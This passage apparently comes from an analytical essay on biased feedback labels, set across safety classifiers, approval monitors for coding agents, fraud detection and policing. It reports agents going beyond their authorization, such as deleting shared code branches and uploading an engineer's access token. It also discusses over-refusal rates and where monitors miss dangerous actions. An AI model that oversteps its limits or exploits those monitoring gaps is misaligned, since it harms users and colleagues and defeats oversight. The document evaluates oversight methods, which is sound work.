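Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 openly available models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. They found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.03). On one benchmark, a DeepSeek model refused only 0.3% of harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 30% of harmful ones, while Airavata refused 41% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of harmful ones. A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence about whether a model is safe. This result compares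 different models, however. If a developer raises the threshold of one classifier so that it blocks less, the number of harmful requests it misses can only stay the same or increase.

Researchers choose test prompts near the boundary between harmful and harmless, so refusal rates on test sets don't show how often ordinary users are wrongly refused. The labels are also fixed in advance. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), the grading model's instructions state that the request is benign, so the model checks only whether a refusal occurred. If the original label is wrong, a justified refusal counts as an error.

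Misses are harder to grade than refusals, even when the prompts are labeled. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge every answer. The judges' figures were very similar for refusals of harmless prompts but differed substantially for harmful answers.

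## Monitors of AI agents: user approvals and staff reports as labels

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, the agent stops before a risky step and asks the user to approve or deny it. A monitor can make these decisions instead, and users' past decisions could serve as labels for training it. Unlike appeals, they cover both allowed and refused actions. But agents never ask users about many powerful commands, and users seem to approve most of the dangerous ones they are asked about.

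### Which actions users get to judge

An action gets a label only if the agent asks about it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, notes that agents differ in which actions require approval, and that developers can approve some kinds of action in advance through their settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover interpreters such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off.

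The operator can see which actions skipped the approval prompt, but it can't assume that users who turn prompts off would have made the same decisions as users who leave them on.

### What a monitor would learn from approvals

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because most prompts concern routine commands that a careful user would approve too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything, but they may reject a plan just to ask for a different one.

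To see what a monitor could learn, suppose the 100,000 requests in the running example are agent actions, 2,000 of them harmful, and the agent asks the user to approve each one. Users deny 3% of all actions, as in Claude Code, and 13.6% of the harmful ones, the rate in an experiment described below.

| | Denied | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 272 | 1,728 |
| Harmless actions | 2,728 | 95,272 |

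Every harmful action here has a label, unlike the misses in the appeals case, but 86% of those labels are wrong. The denials are also poor examples of harm, since only 9% of them concern harmful actions.

A monitor whose predictions matched users' decisions on average would give a harmful action a 13.6% chance of denial. If it blocked only what users would probably deny, it would let all 2,000 harmful actions through. Users still deny harmful actions nearly five times as often as harmless ones, so a monitor with a much lower threshold might catch them, but it would also block whatever else users often deny. A user may deny a command because it is slow or because they prefer another tool, and the monitor can't distinguish that from a denial on safety grounds.

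Users know what they meant by their instructions, which outside reviewers often don't. The classifier that replaces the user in Claude Code's auto mode also has trouble inferring this. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without meaning that the agent could overwrite the project's history. A careful denial would be a valuable label in such a case, but a reflexive approval would teach the monitor that the user had consented.

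### An experiment with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to test how carefully people read permission prompts. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier.

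| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the planted commands and the classifier stopped 89%. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session denied it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these two rates come from different people. Fatigue is a likely explanation for the difference, but the later group may also have included more people who click quickly, since they get through more prompts.

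The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, which may have made them careless. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic measured false alarms separately on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, and the March version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of those actions. A command swapped into an unrelated task may also be easier for a classifier to detect than one that grows out of the task.

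Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, where it also promoted longer uninterrupted runs and reported that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code submissions. But modest flaws in the design could hardly reverse the result, because the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers denied only 6 that the classifier allowed.

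The result applies to people who click through prompts the way these testers did. In its March article, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. An operator could give more weight in training to decisions made early in a session, but about 83% of those early labels on dangerous commands would still be wrong.

### When the agent stops asking

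*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns directly from its user's approvals. The agent predicts whether the user would approve an action, based on 13 features such as the size of the change and earlier denials of similar actions, and updates the prediction after each decision. In their demonstration, it silently carried out actions that scored above 0.90, carried out those between 0.20 and 0.90 but listed them for later inspection, and asked the user about the rest.

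If Hedwig's users behaved like Anthropic's testers and its score were an accurate forecast, a dangerous command would score about 0.86. Hedwig would then run the command and tell the user afterwards, unless one of its fixed rules stopped it. Hedwig also asks less often once a user has approved at least 90% of actions, a level that Claude Code users exceed on average.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on invented developers, whose decisions followed consistent rules. With a cautious developer's history, it asked about all four actions that a judging model had marked as needing a check, and about two others. This suggests that Hedwig can learn a consistent preference, but the test didn't show how it handles approvals from developers who are tired. Hedwig records how carefully a person reviews changes, which might help separate considered approvals from reflexive ones.

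Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which personal data people would let an agent share. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, they report that it matched people's choices 85.1% of the time, compared with 69% for always predicting "allow". But when participants wrongly believed that a piece of data was necessary for the task, they agreed to share it 78.2% of the time, even though the study had warned them that the agent might ask for too much. Because accuracy here means agreement with the user, a model is scored as correct when it predicts a mistaken approval.

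Labels of this kind are also becoming rarer. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor. In auto mode, the classifier makes most of the decisions, and the user's feedback starts to resemble an appeal.

In Codex's Auto-review mode, a second agent rules on actions that would cross the limits of the sandbox, the restricted area in which Codex normally works. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user can approve a recently denied action for one retry. The reviewing agent takes the approval into account when it reconsiders the action, but can still refuse. The approval doesn't extend to similar actions later.

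Few denials are likely to get that far. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 720 went to the reviewing agent. It approved 713 and denied 7. In four of the seven cases Codex found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped and asked the user. If a wrongful denial delays the agent only briefly, nobody may be annoyed enough to contest it.

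### How companies choose the test cases

A company can avoid training its monitor on users' decisions and still depend on those decisions to test it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. These cases came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or somebody flagged it later, so the test could not include dangerous actions that an employee approved and nobody noticed afterwards.

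The classifier missed 4% of the planted commands that testers denied (6 of 143) and 12% of those they approved (110 of 910). A test set made only from the testers' denials would have put its miss rate at 4%, when the rate across all planted commands was 11%. Anthropic's 52 cases should be less skewed, because some of them got past the employee and were discovered later.

Engineers also tuned the classifier on these 52 cases and used them to choose between designs, which tends to make the measured miss rate too low. The sample is also small. Even if it were random, nine misses out of 52 would be compatible with a miss rate from about 9% to 30%. The test supports the conclusion that the classifier misses some dangerous actions that people notice, but it can't give the miss rate for all dangerous actions, which may well be higher.

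The 10,000 ordinary actions don't fill this gap. They can be used to measure false alarms, because nearly all of them should be harmless. To count misses, someone would have to look for harmful actions among the roughly 9,960 that the classifier allowed. Anthropic also generated 1,000 attempts to send data to outsiders, and the classifier missed 5.7% of them. Nobody had to notice these attempts for them to be included in the test, but they cover only one kind of harm.

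Anthropic's comparison of real sessions has a different selection problem. It includes only sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allowed this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic concludes that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions.

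That doesn't follow from the two percentages, because they are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 63. Suppose they also flag harmless sessions, for a total of 1,000 in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, perhaps because longer runs set off more minor alarms. Serious harm then appears in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions, even though its rate across all sessions is the same in both modes.

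The safety systems may also overlook the same things as the auto mode classifier, in which case harm that gets past the classifier would tend to be missing from the flagged sessions too. And users choose their mode, so the two groups may do different work. The results therefore support only the narrower finding that flagged manual sessions were more likely than flagged auto mode sessions to contain serious unrequested harm. Comparing the modes themselves would require knowing how many sessions of each kind the systems flagged and what a sample of the unflagged ones contained.

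OpenAI uses approvals to measure convenience. Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review allowed 99.1% of the actions that users had approved. This is a reasonable way to estimate how often the reviewer would obstruct users, but it would be a poor way to estimate mistakes. The same standard would count as false alarms all 800 dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier blocked after testers had approved them. To measure safety, OpenAI used artificial cases, because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Auto-review stopped 90.3% of the artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

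### Staff reports as a check on the monitor

OpenAI also runs a monitor that checks the work of its internal coding agents and raises alerts. In March 2026 the company said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not reported. IT Brief UK reports that the system had by then covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff.

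The strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of reports. A monitor that catches only 55% of the incidents that employees report would catch five out of five about one time in twenty. A monitor that catches 94% would catch fifty out of fifty about as often. But even a thousand reports would provide little evidence about incidents that employees don't notice.

A method called capture-recapture tries to estimate those from the overlap between two detectors. Ecologists use it to count fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. For a monitor, let M be the number of real incidents it flags, S the number that staff report, and B the number that appear on both lists. If the monitor is as likely to catch a reported incident as any other, its catch rate is about B/S, and the total number of incidents is about

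N = M × S / B

Suppose a company's agents cause 100 incidents. The monitor flags 60 and staff report 20, including 12 that the monitor also flagged. The monitor therefore caught 60% of the reported incidents, which gives an estimated total of 60 / (12 / 20) = 100, the true number. Together, the monitor and staff found 68 incidents. Neither the monitor nor staff caught the other 32.

Now suppose that 50 of the incidents are obvious, such as deleted files, and 50 are subtle. The monitor flags all the obvious ones and 10 of the subtle ones, which again makes 60. Staff again report 20, but all are obvious, so all 20 are on the monitor's list. The estimate becomes 60 × 20 / 20 = 60, which omits the 40 incidents that nobody detected.

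Whenever the monitor has flagged every incident that staff reported, B equals S and the formula gives N = M. This implies that the monitor missed nothing, regardless of how many incidents it actually missed. Analyzing obvious and subtle incidents separately doesn't help in this example, because staff reported no subtle ones and the formula would divide zero by zero.

Anthropic's experiment allows a test of the method on real decisions, because the true number of dangerous commands is known. The testers stopped 143, the classifier stopped 937, and 137 commands were stopped by both. The formula estimates a total of 978, close to the true total of 1,053. However, the method is meant to estimate how many commands got past both detectors, and its estimate is 35 when the true number is 110. That estimate is too low by two-thirds, even though the two detectors overlapped only somewhat more than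 chance would predict.

The estimated total can also be too high. If a monitor blocks harmful actions before they do damage, staff will mostly report the ones it let through, so the lists will overlap too little. The lists must also contain only real incidents, so an analyst would have to remove false alarms and deliberate tests first.

### Card fraud and the missing customer

Banks have long combined quick labels from investigators with slower ones from customers. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes a system at the payments company Worldline that raises 100 alerts a day. Investigators contact the cardholders to find out whether the transactions were fraud. Only about 0.2% of all transactions are fraudulent, and investigators don't have time to check randomly chosen ones, so their labels cover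 the transactions that the system ranks as most suspicious.

Customers can supply some of the missing labels by disputing charges that raised no alert. In the more complex version of the system, one classifier learns from recent investigations and another from transactions old enough that the company can treat their true status as known. The final score is a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores. The first classifier learns new kinds of fraud quickly if they raise alerts. The second can also learn from fraud that the alerts missed, but only after a delay.

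Customers also miss some fraud. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that their reports may arrive several days later, and that some people rarely check their statements. According to *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020), fraud labels usually come from requests to reverse a charge, although some requests have nothing to do with fraud. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that when labels are delayed, those received so far can't guarantee any limit on the current error rate without an assumption about those still to come. With agents, that assumption is harder to defend when a company has just replaced the underlying model.

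Still, the cardholder is a useful second detector, because missing money gives them a reason to complain and a statement lists every transaction. AI agents have no obvious counterpart to the cardholder. The user who assigned the task comes closest, but an agent working alone for hours may carry out hundreds of actions, and the user may look only at the result. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 experienced developers, of whom 13 worried about subtle bugs getting through code review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Both would make users worse at spotting the agent's mistakes later.

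Often the person harmed is someone else. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that deleted shared branches of a code project and one that uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. A colleague whose branch disappears will probably ask what happened, so colleagues and system administrators could report deletions much as cardholders report missing money. The engineer has no reason to suspect that the token was copied, because it still works, so that kind of incident would probably surface only if a security team went looking or somebody misused the token.

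## What the cases share, and what repeated retraining does

In most of the cases so far, labels arrive for some of the four outcomes and rarely or never for the others. The table below compares the cases, treating a refused loan, a jailed defendant and an excessive tax assessment as blocks. The last column shows which way the visible mistakes push a model that learns from these labels.

| Setting | Outcomes that get labels | Who triggers the label | Who or what settles it | Push on the model |
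|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending and bail | Misses and correct passes | Lender or judge, by approving or releasing | Repayment or court attendance | Stricter |
| Insurance denials and fraud findings | Wrongful and correct blocks | Patient, doctor or accused person | Insurer, agency or judge | More lenient |
| Property tax | Wrongful and correct blocks | Homeowner | Assessor or Board of Review | Lower assessments |
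| Social media | Some of all four | Author or another user | Platform, sometimes an outside body | Either way |
| Chatbot ratings | Answers that prompt a reaction | User | The same user | Towards answers that please |
| Safety classifiers | Mostly wrongful blocks | Blocked user, occasionally a researcher | AI company | Mostly more lenient |
| Agent approvals | All four, for actions the agent asks about | Agent, by asking | User | More lenient |
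| Card fraud | Both kinds of block, and some misses | Bank's alert or cardholder | Investigator and cardholder | Either way |

Lending and bail data bias a model in the opposite direction from appeals because their labels come only from people who were approved or released. A lender sees every default on the loans it makes but never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid.

Six biases recur in these cases:

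- Misses go uncorrected. A guilty suspect has no reason to point out that the police failed to make an arrest, as Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* (2005) notes.
- The people who complain are unrepresentative. In Cook County, few appeals came from the most over-assessed properties.
- Overturn rates mislead. In 2019, Medicare Advantage insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials, although only about 13% of sampled denials were wrong.
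- Reviewers err. Paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted.
- Some complaints are strategic. Los Angeles police officers believed that gang members made false accusations to harm their careers, according to Prendergast (2021), in *Drive and Wave*.
- Evaluations can flatter the model. Horowitz and colleagues construct cases in which a screening model is more accurate on the whole pool of candidates than on the people who end up applying.

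A change that reduces one bias can leave another unchanged or make it worse. An easier appeal form would lead a wider range of people to appeal, but it would still reveal no misses and might bring in more strategic complaints.

### A second round of the running example

Suppose engineers retrain the classifier on the 80 overturned blocks, the next 100,000 requests are of the same kinds as the first, and people appeal at the same rates as before. The new classifier is more lenient towards requests that resemble the 80. Assume it lets through 200 harmless requests that the old one would have blocked, along with 100 harmful ones that look similar. Both numbers are invented, and the operator could not work out the real ones from its appeal records.

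| | First round | Second round | Can the operator see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 1,000 | 700 | Yes |
| Appeals | 110 | 65 | Yes |
| Overturned blocks | 80 | 40 | Yes |
| Overturn rate | 73% | 62% | Yes |
| Wrongful blocks | 400 | 200 | No |
| Misses | 1,400 | 1,500 | No |
| Share of harmful requests caught | 30% | 25% | No |

Every figure the operator can see has improved. Part of the improvement is real, since wrongful blocks have halved. The 100 new misses show up only as a fall in unsuccessful appeals from 30 to 25, because 5% of the people who made those requests used to appeal. The operator may not notice such a small change, and would probably welcome it if it did.

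Whether the retraining was worthwhile depends on the cost of a miss. Let a miss cost c times as much as a wrongful block. If retraining frees b harmless requests and h harmful ones, it pays when

b / h > c

Here b/h is 2, so the change is worthwhile only if a miss is less than twice as bad as a wrongful block. That might be true of a spam filter. If a miss is ten times as bad, freeing 200 harmless requests justifies fewer than 20 new misses. Because the original blocks contained three harmful requests for every two harmless ones, the retrained classifier would then have to free harmless requests at more than 15 times the rate of harmful ones. In the example, it frees them at three times the rate.

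Later rounds could be worse. Suppose each retraining again frees half of the remaining wrongful blocks and a sixth of the remaining correct ones. The second retraining then frees 100 harmless requests and 83 harmful ones, and the third frees 50 and 69. The third does more harm than good even if a miss costs no more than a wrongful block, yet the number of overturned blocks halves again, from 20 to 10. (In practice the drift might slow, because each round supplies fewer overturned blocks to learn from.)

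### When only reports of harm arrive

Now suppose that blocked users can't appeal, but other people report 10% of the misses, and reviewers discard unfounded reports. The operator gets 140 examples of harmful requests that got through. Assume that a classifier retrained on them catches 300 more harmful requests but also blocks 1,500 more harmless ones, which is only 1.5% of the harmless requests that used to pass.

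In the next round, misses fall from 1,400 to 1,100 and reports from 140 to 110. Wrongful blocks rise from 400 to 1,900, but nobody records them. The operator again sees only the improvement, but the change is worthwhile only if a miss does more than five times as much harm as a wrongful block.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a real safety classifier became stricter in this way after it was fine-tuned on 480 labels already collected since its traffic changed. The share of harmful items it caught rose by 6.3 percentage points, but in four of five runs it exceeded its earlier limit on wrongful blocks. The researchers could see this because they tested for wrongful blocks separately, which an operator with only reports of harm cannot do.

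### When two channels balance

With both appeals and reports, the two pushes can cancel out, though only under fairly strict conditions. Suppose the engineers choose whichever classifier would produce the fewest successful complaints. Write W for the number of wrongful blocks, M for the number of misses, a_w for the share of wrongful blocks that people appeal, and q for the share of misses that people report. If reviewers never err, the engineers minimize

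a_w·W + q·M

The operator's actual losses are proportional to

W + c·M

Both lead to the same classifier if q / a_w = c. For example, if a miss is ten times as bad as a wrongful block, people must be ten times as likely to report a miss as to appeal a wrongful block. With the rates used here, 10% and 20%, the engineers would in effect treat a miss as half as bad as a wrongful block. An operator who thinks a miss is ten times as bad could not fix this by raising the reporting rate, because q would have to be 200%. The operator would have to give reports more weight than appeals.

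The formula also covers cases with only one kind of feedback. A classifier that blocks nothing gets a perfect score when there are no reports, and so does one that blocks everything when there are no appeals.

The two rates must also be in the right ratio for each kind of request, not just on average. If members of closed groups never report anything, the classifier will become too lenient in those groups, even if appeals and reports balance across the platform.

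Some systems have an update rule that fixes how much confirmed and rejected alarms count. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that compares prompts with stored examples of good and bad patterns. When a prompt closely matches a bad example, the monitor raises an alert, which the user can label true or false. At the next retraining, each alarm labeled false multiplies the matching example's weight by 0.7, and each one labeled true multiplies it by 1.1. The weight holds steady only if users confirm about 3.7 alarms for every one they reject, since 1.1^3.7 × 0.7 is about 1.

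If users label false alarms four times as readily as true ones, as with appeals in the running example, an example needs about 15 true alarms for every false one to keep its weight. Bad prompts that raise no alert get no label. The monitor has some protection because weights can't fall below 0.05 and the system tests the old and new sets of examples before adopting a change.

### A police force with one strong channel

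Complaints can have the same effect on people. Prendergast (2003) argues in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* that officials may give in to unjustified demands to avoid a complaint, and that agencies can have good reason to respond by ignoring some legitimate complaints.

The Los Angeles police accidentally tested something close to this. In 1998, after a scandal over crimes by an anti-gang squad, the department began to investigate every complaint against an officer. Prendergast argues that this mostly gave leverage to suspects, not victims. By 2002 the number of arrests per crime had fallen by 40%. Officers called their new habit "drive and wave". Late that year, commanders gained the power to dismiss complaints they considered frivolous, and by 2006 the arrest rate had returned to its 1998 level. The rate hardly changed in the areas policed by the county sheriff, even those surrounded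 by city police territory.

Arrests for narcotics and prostitution, where there is usually no victim to complain if an officer does nothing, fell by almost half.

In Prendergast's model, an officer weighs the risk of a victim's complaint about inaction against the risk of a suspect's complaint about excessive force. Stronger oversight by suspects deters force, but it also drives away officers who meant to use none, because an encounter can escalate or an investigator can wrongly blame them. The more often either happens, the more pressure from victims is needed to keep careful officers at work. Errors in reviewing one kind of complaint can therefore upset the balance even if the number of each kind stays the same.

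Some of the earlier arrests may have depended on illegal force, so the fall in arrests was not purely a loss. When oversight weakened again, the use of force per crime rose by 35%. Homicides rose by 49% between 1998 and 2002 while staying flat in the sheriff's areas. This evidence is weaker because the two areas had different trends beforehand.

### How small differences grow

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves how far repeated updates can amplify a small difference. Its model has one officer and two neighborhoods, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighborhood. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same color to the urn.

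If crime is equally common in both neighborhoods, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on how many balls of each color the urn started with, so the system never learns that the crime rates are equal. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime when patrolling A and an 11% chance when patrolling B, the officer eventually spends all their time in B, although B has only 52% of the crime.

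Reports from residents weaken this effect, because people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose B has more crime, and let s be A's true share of it. A's long-run share of patrols is then

x = (1 + k)/2 − √[((1 + k)/2)² − s·k]

where k is the weighted sum of the two neighborhoods' rates of reported crime, divided by the weighted difference between their rates of discovered crime. Say the crime rates are 10% in A and 20% in B, so that A should get 33% of patrols. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, k is 3 and A gets 27%. If reports have only a tenth of the total weight, k is 1/3 and A gets 9%. With no reports it gets none.

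The drift stops completely only if the system ignores crimes that patrols discover or discounts them where patrols are frequent. Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, a commercial program, with data from Oakland, and it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

They also assume that reports reflect true crime rates, which is optimistic. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites evidence from Kensington that racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes, while police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents. According to *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026), a model trained on such records may learn reporting habits as well as crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of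 Predictive Policing* (2026) simulates Baltimore with the same reporting rate in every neighborhood, and lists this as a limitation. It also suggests that the bias could reverse direction over longer periods.

Upheld blocks can work like discovered crimes, because each one makes the classifier more likely to block requests of the same kind, which produces more rulings on that kind. Overturned blocks lead to fewer blocks and therefore fewer appeals, so this loop shrinks instead of growing. It stops when no wrongful blocks are left to overturn, even if many misses have built up by then.

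### Retraining on the model's own decisions

The drift can be faster if the operator also treats the model's own decisions as labels, for example by recording every passed request as harmless. Xie and Zhang (2024) study this in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, using college admissions as an example. Each year applicants learn what last year's model rewarded and improve their applications accordingly. The college then retrains the model on its old data, a few new applicants assessed by people, and many assessed by the model.

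One illustration starts with four training examples, two of them labeled qualified. Four applicants then improve themselves, and three are now qualified, but the model accepts all four and adds them to the training data as qualified. The college also adds two human-labeled examples, one of them qualified. The share of training examples labeled qualified has then risen from 50% to 70%, so the next model is more likely to accept applicants.

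Xie and Zhang prove that the acceptance rate rises every round. If the ratio of human labels to model labels is below a threshold that depends on the population, the acceptance rate eventually approaches 100%. In several of their datasets, one human label for every 20 model labels was below that threshold. Meanwhile, the share of applicants who are truly qualified can fall, because people have less reason to improve when the model accepts nearly everyone.

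The proof assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly and that applicants really become better qualified. Rewording a harmful request to get it past a classifier doesn't make it less harmful, so the theorem doesn't cover that case directly. But each disguised request that passes would enter the training data labeled harmless.

Treating missing labels as negative can also widen a gap between groups. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, discuss medical models that count untested patients as healthy. Doctors test women too rarely for cardiovascular disease, so such a model may underestimate women's risk and recommend even fewer tests for them. Decisions can also affect who comes forward, so a whole group may disappear from the pool of candidates. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) identifies this as one of five kinds of feedback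 loop.

Some changes between rounds have nothing to do with retraining. Liu found that in Cook County's southern suburbs, the over-assessment of cheap homes relative to expensive ones shrank by nearly a fifth while the 2017 assessments were still in force, because prices in cheap neighborhoods had risen faster. The new model was introduced in 2023, just as price growth stalled, and its values were too high in the neighborhoods where prices had risen fastest. An operator who compares complaints before and after a retraining could likewise credit or blame the classifier for a difference caused by a change in what people ask.

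## Corrections that use the records already held

An operator that knows its appeals are a skewed sample can try to correct for the skew without reviewing more cases. Statisticians have several methods for this, but each needs something the appeal records don't contain, usually the rate at which wrongly blocked people appeal or an assumption in its place.

### Inverse-probability weighting

Inverse-probability weighting counts each labelled case as 1/p cases, where p was its chance of getting a label. For a performance measure m, such as whether the model's decision was right, Corbin and colleagues use

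estimate = Σ (m_i / p_i) / Σ (1 / p_i)

where both sums run over the labelled cases.

If the operator knows the appeal rates, this correction gives the right number of wrongful blocks for both groups in the two-group version of the running example. Wrongly blocked people appeal 35% of the time in group A and 5% of the time in group B. The 70 overturned blocks in group A therefore stand for 70/0.35 = 200 wrongful blocks, and the 10 in group B stand for 10/0.05 = 200.

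But the operator can't observe the 35% appeal rate without knowing how many people it wrongly blocked. It knows only that 11% of all blocks are appealed. Weighting by that rate gives 80/0.11 = 727 wrongful blocks, when there are actually 400, and an error rate of 73%, the same as the overturn rate. Using a separate appeal rate for each group helps a little. People appeal 17% of blocks in group A and 5% in group B, which gives estimates of 412 and 200 wrongful blocks and an overall error rate of 61%. The estimate for group B is right only because its wrongly and rightly blocked members happen to appeal at the same rate. In group A, wrongly blocked people are seven times as likely to appeal as rightly blocked ones, and no recorded feature explains the difference.

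The records give only the product of the error rate and the appeal rate among wrongful blocks, not either rate separately. Successful appeals make up 8% of blocks because 40% of blocks are wrong and 20% of those are appealed, but only the 8% can be calculated from the records. A log of copied chatbot answers has the same limitation.

Simulations by Corbin and colleagues show when weighting works. The model's true accuracy was 75%, but it appeared to be 63% when labels arrived mostly for cases that were hard to classify and 85% when they arrived mostly for easy ones. Weighting brought both figures back to 75%. It also corrected precision when the chance of a label depended on the true answer, but only because the researchers had set those chances and could put them into the formula.

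Some measures need no correction when the chance of a label depends only on the true answer. One is AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Under that condition, an operator could use its 80 overturned and 30 upheld blocks to test how well a new classifier tells the two kinds of block apart, but not to estimate how many there are of each. The two-group example breaks this condition too, because group A's wrongful blocks are over-represented.

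Even the right weights can give a noisy estimate. If 200 people each have a 5% chance of appealing, the number of appeals typically varies by about 3 from month to month. Each appeal counts as 20, so the estimate is typically off by about 60 for group B and about 20 for group A.

### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation combines weighting with a model that predicts the missing answers. For each block i, the operator calculates

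μ(x_i) + [D_i / π(x_i)] × (Y_i − μ(x_i))

and averages the results over all blocks. Here μ is the predicted chance that a block with recorded features x was wrong, and π is the predicted chance of an appeal. D is 1 if the person appealed and 0 otherwise, and Y is 1 if the reviewer overturned the block. The second term uses the model's errors on appealed blocks to correct its predictions for all of them.

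Suppose everyone in group A appeals 35% of the time, whether or not the block was wrong. The group's 500 blocks then lead to 175 appeals, of which 70 succeed. A bad model predicts that 60% of the blocks, or 300, were wrong. Among the appealed blocks it predicts 105, which is 35 more than the reviewers found. Dividing by 0.35 scales this error up to 100 for the whole group, and subtracting that from 300 gives the true number, 200. If the model correctly predicts 40%, its errors on the appealed blocks cancel out, and a wrong value for π does no harm. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) explains that the estimate is consistent, meaning it approaches the truth as data accumulate, if either of the two models is correct.

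This protects against a badly built model but not against private information. In the running example as it stands, group A's appeals succeed 82% of the time. A model trained on those rulings predicts 82% for all the group's blocks and matches the rulings exactly, so the correction is zero and the estimate is 412 again. That estimate is twice the true number, even though both models describe the records accurately.

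Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they don't know which patients were exposed to a drug or a hazard. In *Addressing Missing Exposures in Causal Inference*, Wang, Stuart and Barnatchez (2026) show that double robustness alone does not remove the bias from analyzing only the patients with complete records. However, *Estimation and Inference for Win Measures with Multiple Ordinal Endpoints* (2026) reports relatively little bias in the scenarios tested where the chance of observing one medical outcome depended on another, which violated the method's assumption. The outcome that caused those gaps could be observed, whereas the gaps in appeals records are caused partly by the missing answers themselves.

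### What the records prove without a model of who appeals

An operator can calculate a range for the error rate without guessing who appeals. The range runs from the rate if every unreviewed block was correct to the rate if every one was wrong. With 890 unreviewed blocks in the running example, this gives the earlier range of 8% to 97%.

The lower figure can be enough to show that an operator has made more errors than it promised. Agarwal and colleagues propose comparing it with an error budget, the largest share of wrongful removals that a platform says in advance it will accept. Suppose the operator in the running example had set a budget of 5%. The 80 overturned blocks are 8% of all blocks, so the operator exceeded its budget even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative. Late appeals can only raise the count, so the operator doesn't have to wait for them.

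Some reversals aren't admissions of a mistake, for example when a reviewer restores an account out of goodwill. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the share of such reversals at which the finding would fail. Here that share is 37.5%, because the remaining 62.5% of the 80 blocks is 50, exactly the budget. That may not be a comfortable margin, since in Medicare Advantage the share may have been half or more.

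Passing the test proves nothing. An operator can pass by making appeals harder or by granting fewer of them, without correcting a single block.

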